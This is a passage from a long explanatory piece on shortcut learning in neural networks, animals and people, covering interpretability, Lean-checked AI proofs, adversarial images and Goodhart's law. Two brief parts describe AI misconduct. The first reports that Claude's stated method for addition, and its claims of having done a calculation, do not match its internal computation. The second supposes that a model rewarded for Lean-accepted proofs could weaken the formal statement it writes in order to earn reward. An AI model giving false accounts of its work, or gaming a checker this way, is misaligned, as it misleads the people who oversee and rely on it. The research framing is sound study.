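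This doesn't refute the bag-of-heuristics explanation. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, in one model, while Nikankin and colleagues also covered subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that nearly half of the important units for each operation were unique to it. Llama-3.1-8B also can't do modular arithmetic when asked explicitly to work modulo 7, 12 or 24, although it can answer questions about weekdays, months and hours. So it can reuse a general method for addition widely and still fail at some arithmetic.

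### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 through a mixture of precise and approximate steps. Single units in a large model often serve several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million *features*, which are easier to interpret. They traced how features affected one another on a given prompt, then tested the results by intervening on the original model.

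The model computes 36 + 59 along two paths. One estimates the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a result near 92. The other finds the last digit, having effectively memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

If that were the whole method, it would work only when the estimate was less than 5 away from the true sum. If the true sum were 95, an estimate of 89 would be closer to 85, and the answer would be wrong by 10. The method would therefore be only as reliable as its estimates, whereas carrying digits works for numbers of any size. But it is more than a collection of memorised sums, because the same feature for 6 and 9 appears in very different settings.

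One of these was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. The model can predict the year of publication by adding the volume number to 1959. The feature was active here too, and when the researchers replaced it with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found similar features for the last digit and the tens digit in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, so this part of the method isn't unique to Claude.

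When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Their tracing found no sign of this method, even when they repeated it on the longer prompt that included the question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) plausibly suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but had to learn its own method for adding without writing out the steps.

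Claude would meet the criterion of explaining and applying a solution, since its explanation and answer are both correct, but the explanation has little to do with how it gets the answer. Anthropic also describes a case where Claude, asked for the cosine of a large number, sometimes says it has done a calculation, though the researchers found no evidence of one inside the model.

These tracings are incomplete. The second network imitates the model imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and describe their examples as success cases. So the absence of carrying from their diagram is weaker evidence than the presence of the two paths, which they could test by intervention.

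### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network's method may also be accurate but useless outside the task it trained on. Kepler used the shape of a planet's orbit to predict where the planet would be. Newton's law of gravitation explains that shape and also applies to problems Kepler's ellipses can't solve. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

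They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, accounting for over 99.99 percent of their variation. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

force = *G* × mass of sun × mass of planet ÷ distance²

where *G* is a constant. If the network had been using something like this law to predict the orbits, a few examples should have been enough. For our own solar system, it saw the correct force at 1 percent of the points, and its predictions at the others were poor.

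To find out what the network had learned instead, Vafa and colleagues trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

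That comparison slightly favored the other model. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so its positions contain very little information about its mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. This could explain some of the poor force predictions.

The researchers found a similar failure in Othello, a board game in which the moves determine the position. They trained several kinds of network to continue games, and the networks' top choices were legal about 90 percent of the time or more. They then gave each board position an arbitrary label and trained the networks to predict the labels from a few examples. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to move sequences that lead to the same position, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different positions. The networks showed this pattern only weakly.

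The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same next moves were legal on both. In another test, networks trained to reconstruct the board often got it wrong, but the board they produced still had the right set of legal moves. The training signal rewarded them for predicting the next move, and they had learned enough about the board to do that.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure with orbits came from the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting representation. The network therefore had to learn which bins were close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it would struggle to find a law that depends on them.

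Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions a network could see, then used probes to look for the force on the planet and the shape of its orbit. In the table, 1 means a probe recovered the quantity perfectly.

| What the probe looked for | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
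|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network that saw two positions represented forces, as Newton would, and one that saw 100 represented ellipses, as Kepler would. We can see why from an approximate formula for a short time step:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

If a network sees just two positions, it only has to work out the acceleration, which in these simulations is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can find the curve they lie on and continue it.

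The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because a long record makes up for noise, so a developer choosing by score would pick this Keplerian network. An ellipse is correct for a single planet orbiting a sun, but it would fail with two suns or if someone needed to know the force. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to handle such changes better, but this is speculation. Their probes show that the network represents the force, but not that it uses it.

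### When a computer can check the whole solution

In all these cases, the score depended only on the network's answers, so more than one method could earn a high score. A mathematical proof is different because the answer must include the steps that lead to the conclusion. Correctly guessing that a theorem is true earns no credit without those steps. If a computer can check every step, there are very few ways to earn the score without doing the task.

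The most widely used program for this is Lean, a programming language and *proof assistant*. A mathematician or an AI system writes the statement and the proof as code. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, then checks that each step follows logically from the previous ones. Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), explain that only the kernel has to be trustworthy. The proof can come from anywhere, including a system that makes many mistakes. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on.

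Checked proofs became much more important in 2026. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), who created the program, describes how Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon settled a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered 1,000 dollars. They had ChatGPT write the formal proof. In June, Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, used one of its models to produce a complete formal proof of a counterexample to a conjecture by Erdős. The proof assumes only the basic axioms of mathematics.

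On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reported in *The Mathocalypse* that they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the main open problems in his field. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems known. OpenAI provided a Lean version of the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

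The release also shows that errors can get through without a checker. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing the proof in some and correcting the statement of the result in others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suspected that people would find more errors.

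About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) by the Xena Project, a group that promotes formal mathematics. The others needed expert readers. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate for a first day, but we can infer little from it about the final number of errors, because careful checking takes much longer than a day. Lean would have immediately rejected a proof containing a false step like the sign error.

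### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, and some of its conventions make a mismatch easy to introduce. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, since there are no negative natural numbers. An author might write "*a* − *b* = 0" to mean that *a* and *b* are equal, but the equation is also true whenever *a* is smaller than *b*.

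An impossible assumption is worse. If a theorem begins "let *n* be an even prime number greater than 2", any conclusion follows because no such number exists, and Lean will accept a correct but worthless proof of it.

Problem 124 on the Erdős Problems website is a well-documented case of a mismatch. The problem is whether sums of different powers of several numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, can produce every sufficiently large number. In November 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle found a Lean proof of a formal version of the problem. Early announcements described this as solving a problem that had been open for nearly 30 years.

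However, that version allowed the zeroth power of each number, which is always 1. A conjecture that Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li published in 1996 is harder because it allows only higher powers. For example, powers of 3, 4 and 7 can make 5 as 4 + 1, but not without the 1. The conjecture also has to require that the numbers have no common factor, since any sum of positive powers of 4, 6 and 8, for instance, is even. Aristotle's proof was valid and answered a question that Erdős had asked in some form, but it left the 1996 conjecture open.

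Mathematicians found the mismatch by reading the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. The main advantage of formal proof is that people only have to check the statement and the definitions it uses. For advanced mathematics that can still be a lot of work, since a single word may depend on hundreds of definitions.

The mismatch would matter more if a model were rewarded in training for proofs that Lean accepts. A statement that is accidentally easy to prove would then be a loophole, like a faulty unit test. If the model also writes the formal statement, it can earn reward by making the statement easier to prove. Developers can reduce the risk by having someone else write the statement and finalize it before the model begins.

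### From the proof to the system that found it

Aaronson (2026), in *On hope*, complained that some readers of his blog still denied that AI had solved the Erdős unit distance problem or any other important one. If the formal statement correctly expresses the problem and Lean accepts the proof, the problem is solved. The proof is equally good whether a person or an AI wrote it, and other mathematicians can build on it without knowing which.

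A formally checked proof is stronger evidence than a correct final answer, because a model can't get a long proof past the kernel with a lucky guess. The kernel checks every step, so the written proof meets the criterion of carrying out a correct method.

But the system didn't necessarily find the proof by following the reasoning in it. In principle, a very simple program could prove any provable theorem by listing all possible strings of symbols in order of length and having Lean check each one until it reached a proof of that theorem. Its proofs would be correct, but nobody would credit the program with mathematical insight.

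Like Block's table machine, this program could never work in practice, because there are far too many strings to check. A real system must have a very effective way to decide what to try. When a proof uses a completely new construction, such as the one Moshkovitz described, the model is also unlikely to have copied its main idea from a proof it had read. We don't yet know how the model chooses what to try. The proof would look the same whether the model had a general grasp of the subject, a huge collection of partial rules like those in Llama's arithmetic, or some combination.

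A proof also doesn't show how often the system succeeds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 unsolved problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. That is a remarkable result, but judging whether the model can handle a particular kind of problem requires knowing about the failures too.

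Researchers can study the process by changing a problem slightly, as they did by moving the coin in CoinRun, and checking whether the system can adapt its proof. Looking inside the network would be more direct, but it is currently difficult at this scale. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and its method captured only a fraction of the computation.

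## Shortcut learning in animals and people

Brains are even harder to inspect than large models, so psychologists mostly learn how animals and people solve a task by changing the task. They found unintended solutions this way long before anyone trained a deep network.

### Animals that used a different cue

At the start of the twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for seeming to count, spell and do arithmetic. He answered questions by stamping a hoof the right number of times. Blackman recounts in *He can do almost everything but talk* that Hans convinced eminent scientists as well as the crowds.

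The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see, and described the case in *Clever Hans (The horse of Mr. Von Osten)*. In 1907 he established that Hans answered correctly only when the questioner also knew the answer. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, Hans was right 89 percent of the time when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, knew the answer and stood in view, but only 6 percent of the time when von Osten didn't know it. (Accounts differ on whether the lower figure comes from these tests or from ones in which Hans couldn't see the questioner.)

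Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture and expression changed slightly as the stamping approached the right number, and he responded to that change. Von Osten did not know he was giving these cues.

Stopping at the cue works for any question Hans could answer by stamping, whether about sums or spelling. Harder questions would therefore have made him look cleverer, and only a test that removed the cue could reveal how he was answering.

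Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story about rats that seemed to have learned to find their way through a maze by telling subtle shades of colour apart, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint on the walls, and once the researchers controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. Nicholas Rawlins told this story to Felix Wichmann, one of Geirhos's co-authors, in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019. Without a published experiment, we can't check how many rats there were or how well the controls worked, so the story is a good illustration but weak evidence.

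Such cases help to explain a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894: researchers should not attribute an animal's behaviour to a higher mental process if a lower one would explain it just as well. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a version for machine learning, in which researchers do not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut is an adequate explanation. This advice helps researchers decide which controls to run, but it can't replace them. The simpler explanation for Hans might have been wrong, so Pfungst had to test it.

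Animals may also miss a useful cue because they already have another. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light means food, it sometimes fails to learn the same about a second, equally reliable signal that starts appearing with the light. Psychologists call this *blocking*. It resembles gradient starvation in networks, where a feature that already gives the right answers leaves little error for the network to learn from.

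### Methods that work well enough

In 1976, the Swedish researchers Ference Marton and Roger Säljö asked students how they had read a text. Some had tried to memorise what it said, while others had tried to work out what the author meant. This difference became the distinction between surface and deep learning. Bob, who learned his history chapter by heart, is a surface learner.

His approach works on multiple-choice exams but usually fails on essay questions. Geirhos and colleagues cite research suggesting that switching to essays discourages students from learning this way. The exam therefore affects how students learn as well as measuring what they know. Bob has little reason to change while he keeps getting good grades, and training similarly does little to remove a shortcut that keeps a network's loss low. Unlike a network, Bob may know what he is doing, since people often adapt deliberately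 to how they are judged.

People can also get stuck with a method without realising it. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring out water using three jars. Suppose the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once, and then fill the 3-unit jar twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

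Luchins gave people several water-jar puzzles that all had the same solution, followed by one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The practised method still works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much easier to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, whereas people who had not done the earlier puzzles usually found the short one.

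The long method causes the same problem as a shortcut, although it isn't one in the everyday sense. Both methods give 20, so a correct answer doesn't show which one a person knows. A puzzle with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a goal of 25 can distinguish them, because the long method gives 42 and the short one, 28 − 3, gives 25. Some of Luchins's practised solvers failed on puzzles like this, even though the subtraction is easy.

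More recent experiments have found something similar in perception. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people first learned that colour didn't matter for a judgement. The participants could then go through hundreds of trials without noticing that colour now always indicated the correct answer.

### Simple rules come first

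To compare people and networks properly, researchers need to give them the same task. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) taught 87 people to sort pictures of eight bees into good and bad ones. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, with two versions of each. A rule based on one feature, such as "short wings are good", sorted more than half of the bees correctly, but not all. People saw each bee 48 times and learned after each answer whether they were right. The researchers also trained small networks with 20 hidden units on the same labels.

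They measured the complexity of a learner's rule by its *sensitivity*, the number of the three features that would change the answer if changed one at a time, averaged over all bees. Someone who calls every bee good has a sensitivity of 0, and someone who looks only at the wings has a sensitivity of 1. A more complex rule might be that short wings are good and long wings bad, except that the labels swap for striped bees with six legs. Changing the wings always changes the label. Changing the body pattern matters only for the half of the bees with six legs, and changing the legs matters only for the striped half. The average sensitivity is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2.

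Sensitivity rose during learning in both people and networks, and both learned the bees that fit a one-feature rule before the others. The early rule also seemed to affect later choices. In a final phase without feedback, the researchers hid one feature of each bee. People who had relied most on wings while learning, for example, also tended to rely on wings here, even though they had since mastered the full task. This result comes from only 20 people, and it could reflect a lasting preference for certain features instead of an effect of the early rule.

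The 2026 study matches people and networks more closely. In it, 207 people sorted bugs over 240 trials, and for each person the researchers trained a network on the same bugs in the same order. A simple rule based on one feature gave the right label for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. When the exceptions were mixed in from the start, people got only 44 percent of them right in the first block of 48 trials. This is below chance, as we would expect if many people were applying the simple rule to the exceptions. By the third block, 48 percent of people were following the simple rule alone and 25 percent had also learned the exceptions.

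Two other groups saw the same bugs equally often but in a different order. For one group, the share of exceptions rose from zero to half over the five blocks, and for the other it fell from half to zero. The table shows which rule best described each learner's answers in a final test.

| Percent of learners | Exceptions added gradually | Exceptions mixed in throughout | Exceptions gradually withdrawn |
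|---|---|---|---|
| People who knew the rule and exceptions | 65.3 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| Networks that did | 51.4 | 41.3 | 29.2 |
| People who followed the simple rule only | 22.2 | 30.2 | 56.9 |
| Networks that did | 19.4 | 39.7 | 58.3 |

The similarity is partly by design, because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and internal noise to fit the human scores, and assumed a fairly high rate of random lapses. But the advantage of adding exceptions gradually doesn't depend on those choices, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of settings they tried.

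They then tested whether earlier learning makes a simple rule harder to abandon. Another 1,027 people first practised on a different set of bugs, learning either a one-feature rule or a rule that combined two features, such as round wings being good on one body pattern and bad on the other. Everyone then attempted the task with exceptions. Among people who had practised the one-feature rule, 42 percent mastered the task when exceptions were mixed in throughout and 79 percent when they were introduced gradually. After the two-feature practice, the figures were 51 and 73 percent, so the order mattered less.

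The networks showed the same pattern, and the researchers could examine them for a cause. After practice with one feature, the hidden layer represented the eight bugs almost entirely along that feature's dimension. When the researchers kept the hidden layer fixed throughout, the type of practice no longer changed how much the gradual order helped. The evidence that something similar happens in people's brains is only indirect and comes from reaction times.

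Even in this task, people and networks differed. People who got the exceptions gradually also did better on the ordinary bugs, but the networks did slightly worse on them, apparently because they forgot part of the rule as exceptions became more common. A final block with the usual mixture of bugs removed this drop in performance.

People and networks therefore both seem to start with a simple rule and add exceptions later. But these experiments made it easy for the same rules to be simple for both, because each network received the bug as three numbers and never had to find the wings or stripes in a picture.

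### Predictive features that people miss

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) had people and networks learn to sort pictures into five categories, finding the useful features for themselves. Each picture consisted of coloured patches arranged into five segments. In the most informative experiments, the overall shape of the figure indicated the category in 80 percent of the training pictures, and the rest had no coherent shape. A second feature indicated the category in every training picture. Depending on the experiment, this feature was the position and colour of a single patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure. Each experiment had 25 participants.

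Using shape when there was one and guessing otherwise would get 84 percent of the training pictures right, while using the second feature could get them all right. After 300 training pictures, the researchers tested people on figures that had the second feature but no coherent shape. When that feature was the single patch, the segment colour or the patch size, people scored between 18 and 24 percent on average, where guessing would give 20 percent. They had learned to use shape but not the second feature, even though it was more reliable.

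The colour of the whole figure was an exception. Of the 25 people, 13 used it when it was no more reliable than shape, and 18 did when it was more reliable. Individuals mostly used either colour or shape, even though using both would have been best.

By contrast, ResNet-50, the standard image network, relied almost exclusively on the second feature in all four experiments when that feature was more reliable. Malhotra and colleagues then tried a version that had first been trained on the repainted ImageNet pictures, which are meant to encourage a preference for shape. It still switched to the more reliable feature, even when they froze all 49 convolutional layers and trained only the final layer.

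The next experiments suggest that preference alone does not explain why people relied on shape. The researchers removed shape, so that only the other feature could help, and gave groups of 10 people 500 training pictures each. People learned the overall colour easily, scoring 99 percent, and reached 52 percent with patch size. They still did no better than guessing with the segment colour and the single patch, although the network learned all four features.

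In a final experiment, the researchers told people which feature to look for, showed them examples, gave them three seconds per picture instead of one, and offered more money. Groups of 10 people still scored at chance when the feature was the segment colour or the single patch.

People had no trouble seeing these features. In a pilot study, people who had to remember a patch's position and find it in a new picture were typically off by only a quarter of the patch's width. Malhotra and colleagues think the difficulty is memory. To learn which segment colour goes with which category, a person may have to remember the colours of all five segments in one picture and compare them with those in earlier pictures, whereas a network isn't limited by memory in this way.

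The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the network could go through its 2,000 training pictures repeatedly until it stopped improving, while people saw only 300 or 500 and couldn't go back over them. A statistical model with no initial bias toward any feature could learn both features from the training sequence, so the pictures contained enough information, but people might have needed much more practice to use it. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might have switched to patch size with more training.

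The people in these experiments behaved rather like the networks that Shah and colleagues studied, which relied on a simple feature that was right 95 percent of the time and ignored complex ones that were always right. People and networks can both settle for a rule that is easy to find, but they find very different rules easy. A convolutional network easily picks up on one patch in a fixed place, which is close to useless for a person, who finds the shape of the whole figure much easier.

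This makes it hard to say that either learner failed. Within the experiment, the network had the better rule. But if someone later drew the same shapes with different patches, people would still recognise them and the network probably would not. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people's insensitivity to local detail may help explain why they recognise distorted pictures so well.

### What players already know

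People use earlier knowledge when they learn a new task, as Lake and colleagues pointed out when they compared people and networks on Frostbite. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this knowledge matters. They built a simple game in which the player must take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They told players to finish as quickly as possible, but not what the goal was. They then changed how the game looked or worked, and tested each version on 120 new players.

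| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects with misleading appearances, such as spikes that look like ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
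| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues to objects masked | 20 | 40 |

Apart from the ladders, every version in the table had the same rules and shortest route. In the original, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, because they could not see that one block was a key and another a door. When the researchers masked everything, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay, which suggests that 20 minutes understates how hard this version was.

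A learning agent was largely unaffected by such changes. The full game was too large for the agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one. People took about 3,000 actions to finish the smaller game in its normal form and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures, whereas the agent took about 4 million either way. In further tests, hiding what the objects were, which blocks were objects or where a player could walk made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image and so benefits when similar things share an appearance.

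These averages include only the five successful runs per version, so they might hide a version in which the agent failed more often. The researchers also trained the agent from scratch on every version, so their results don't contradict Lake and colleagues, who expected recolouring the objects to ruin the play of a network that had already learned the game. An agent that learns two differently coloured versions equally fast may still be unable to play one after training only on the other.

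Much of people's speed on a new game therefore comes from context. We recognise a ladder and assume that we can climb it, much as an image classifier uses grass to predict a cow. The assumption is usually right because game designers draw ladders for people to climb. A network trained from scratch has to learn that ladders can be climbed, so it is far slower, but it also has no such assumptions to unlearn.

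Prior knowledge can even make people do worse than chance. Dubey and colleagues built another small game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players resembled the CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level because it had always been rewarded there. But their guess was sensible, since nothing on the screen suggested other rewards.

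### Can adversarial images fool people?

Adversarial examples seem to be the clearest case of a difference between human and machine vision, because people still see a panda in an altered picture that a network labels a gibbon. But people usually have plenty of time to look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by a burst of visual noise, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. Some pictures contained a change that made networks choose the wrong answer. Others contained the same change flipped upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but hardly affects networks.

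*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same researchers, reports results for what appears to be the same experiment. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial change than with the upside-down one. Part of this difference may be because the adversarial change covered up important details of the animal. People still made slightly more errors with it when they had unlimited time.

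The later experiments avoid this problem. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. One version was changed faintly towards one category, such as "cat", and the other towards another, such as "truck", though the original photograph showed neither. People had to say which version looked more like a cat, and in other trials which looked more like a truck. If they had been picking the more distorted picture, their choices wouldn't have depended on the question.

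People's choices leaned toward the networks' predictions. With the smallest change, two brightness levels out of 256, they agreed with the prediction 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the changes agreed 85.3 percent of the time. People seem to pick up some of the same faint patterns, but the patterns influence them very little. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the influence may be small because people learn from richer experience, use their eyes for much more than naming objects, perceive depth, and have many feedback connections in the visual system.

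Another kind of adversarial image looks like an abstract pattern or television static, yet a network confidently labels it as an object. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 such images and asked them to guess which of two labels a machine had given each one. They picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time. In another version with all 48 labels to choose from, 88 percent of people did better than chance, which Zhou and Firestone took as evidence of general agreement with the machine.

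In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found that this figure makes the agreement look much stronger than it was. A person who matched the machine on 2 of the 48 images counted as doing better than chance. On average, people in the harder version matched it on about 10 percent of images, compared with 2 percent for guessing, and nobody matched it on as many as half.

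Dujmović and colleagues also suspected that people were using superficial clues to rule out unlikely answers. In one example, a network labels an image containing a glowing orange curve "volcano" with more than 99 percent confidence. "Volcano" is a good guess if the other options are random, but the curve helps little when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also have a glowing curve. Across ten images, people agreed with the network 50 percent of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5 percent of the time when the researchers chose similar ones, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

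Training networks to resist small adversarial changes does not necessarily make them categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with 1,008 generated images on which two such networks confidently disagreed. One network might label an image a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the same two answers, with ten people judging each image. On images designed to make a particular network err, people agreed with that network between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, depending on the network. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other people about 86 percent of the time.

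The average across the networks has to be 50 percent, because when two networks give opposite answers, anyone who disagrees with one must agree with the other. It is still informative that each of the four networks scored near 50 percent. A network that categorised images as people do would have scored about as well as the human majority, and the others would have scored lower on average.

Seventeen other robust networks, which Reznik and colleagues didn't use to make the images, give a better measure of the general gap. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Networks that better resisted small changes weren't noticeably closer to people.

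All these images still came from a search for weaknesses in networks. A computer can try thousands of images on a network and keep improving the ones that come closest to fooling it, but nobody can do that with one person's visual system. Individual people may have weaknesses that no experiment has yet been able to search for.

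## How people game the measures they are judged by

Video games reward people with points too, and players look for the easiest way to earn them. In many online role-playing games, characters grow stronger by collecting experience points and in-game money, usually for defeating enemies or doing something skilful. As Buckner explains, designers try to make every way of earning these about equally difficult, slow and enjoyable. If the designers get the balance wrong, players find the easy route, called an *exploit*, and share it on message boards. Tens of thousands may then repeat it for days.

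Buckner's closest parallel to the boat in the lagoon comes from the game Fallout 4. Building a copper statue of a baseball player earns a little experience, so players built and dismantled tens of thousands of them, for twelve hours straight, until statues filled an abandoned town. He thinks this looks just as pathological as the boat's circling if we watch it with the same detachment. Yet we blame the game's design rather than the players' understanding of it, and the developers change what the game rewards.

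Buckner doesn't report how many players did this or why. Presumably most wanted the points for something else, such as a character strong enough for the rest of the game, and they could go back to playing normally at any time. The example shows that people will do something very dull for a score, but not how often they game the measures that matter at work, or what damage it does.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

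In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where governments try to steer the economy through quantities that have moved with it in the past. The better-known wording of his law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about audits of British universities in 1997.

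Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, also dates from the 1970s. It states that the more people use a quantitative social indicator, such as test scores, to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to distort and corrupt the process it is supposed to monitor. If a school system rewards test scores, Goodhart's law predicts that the scores will become a worse guide to what pupils know, and Campbell's law predicts that the teaching may also get worse.

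Strathern's version is too strong if taken literally. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) stress that a measure often becomes only somewhat less accurate when it becomes a target. They also discuss a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, in which a measure can mislead without anyone gaming it. Suppose exam scores depend equally on skill and luck. Pupils who score 20 points above the mean are then, on average, only 10 points above it in skill, so a college that admits the top scorers will get less skilled students than the scores suggest, even if nobody cheated or crammed.

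### Cheating by teachers in Chicago

In the 1990s, Chicago's public schools gave pupils standardised tests every year. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched the answers from more than 35,000 classes for signs that teachers or administrators had cheated.

One sign is a large jump in scores followed by poor progress the next year, because answers that a teacher supplied don't help pupils on their next test. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest) and calculated

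(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next gets 1.8. A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.5, as we might expect after a year with an excellent teacher, gets about 1.15.

Jacob and Levitt also looked for suspicious patterns of answers, such as a group of pupils giving the same answers to a run of hard questions, or pupils missing easy questions but getting difficult ones right. In classes that probably didn't cheat, odd answers and odd score changes are almost unrelated, so an excess of classes with both points to cheating. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classes each year. They couldn't tell whether the adults had changed answer sheets, given out answers during the test or taught from a copy of the exam beforehand.

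In 2002 the school system let them check their method. A few weeks after the regular spring tests, more than 100 classes took another test under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows how much the classes had gained since the previous spring, in the test's units.

| Type of class | Reading, regular test | Reading, retest | Maths, regular test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
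| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All classes in the city | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |

The suspected classes lost a large part of their gains within weeks, while the classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept nearly all of theirs. Each group had only 16 to 39 classes, but the difference is hard to explain without cheating. When Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating by correcting six answers for half the students in a class, their method caught it less than 60 percent of the time.

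Cheating increased when more depended on the scores. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it also began to hold back low-scoring pupils in some grades. Cheating then rose sharply in low-scoring classes but not in the others. For a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by an estimated 0.43 percentage points, and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65. These increases are large compared with the average cheating rate, which was 1.1 percent by the same strict definition.

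### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

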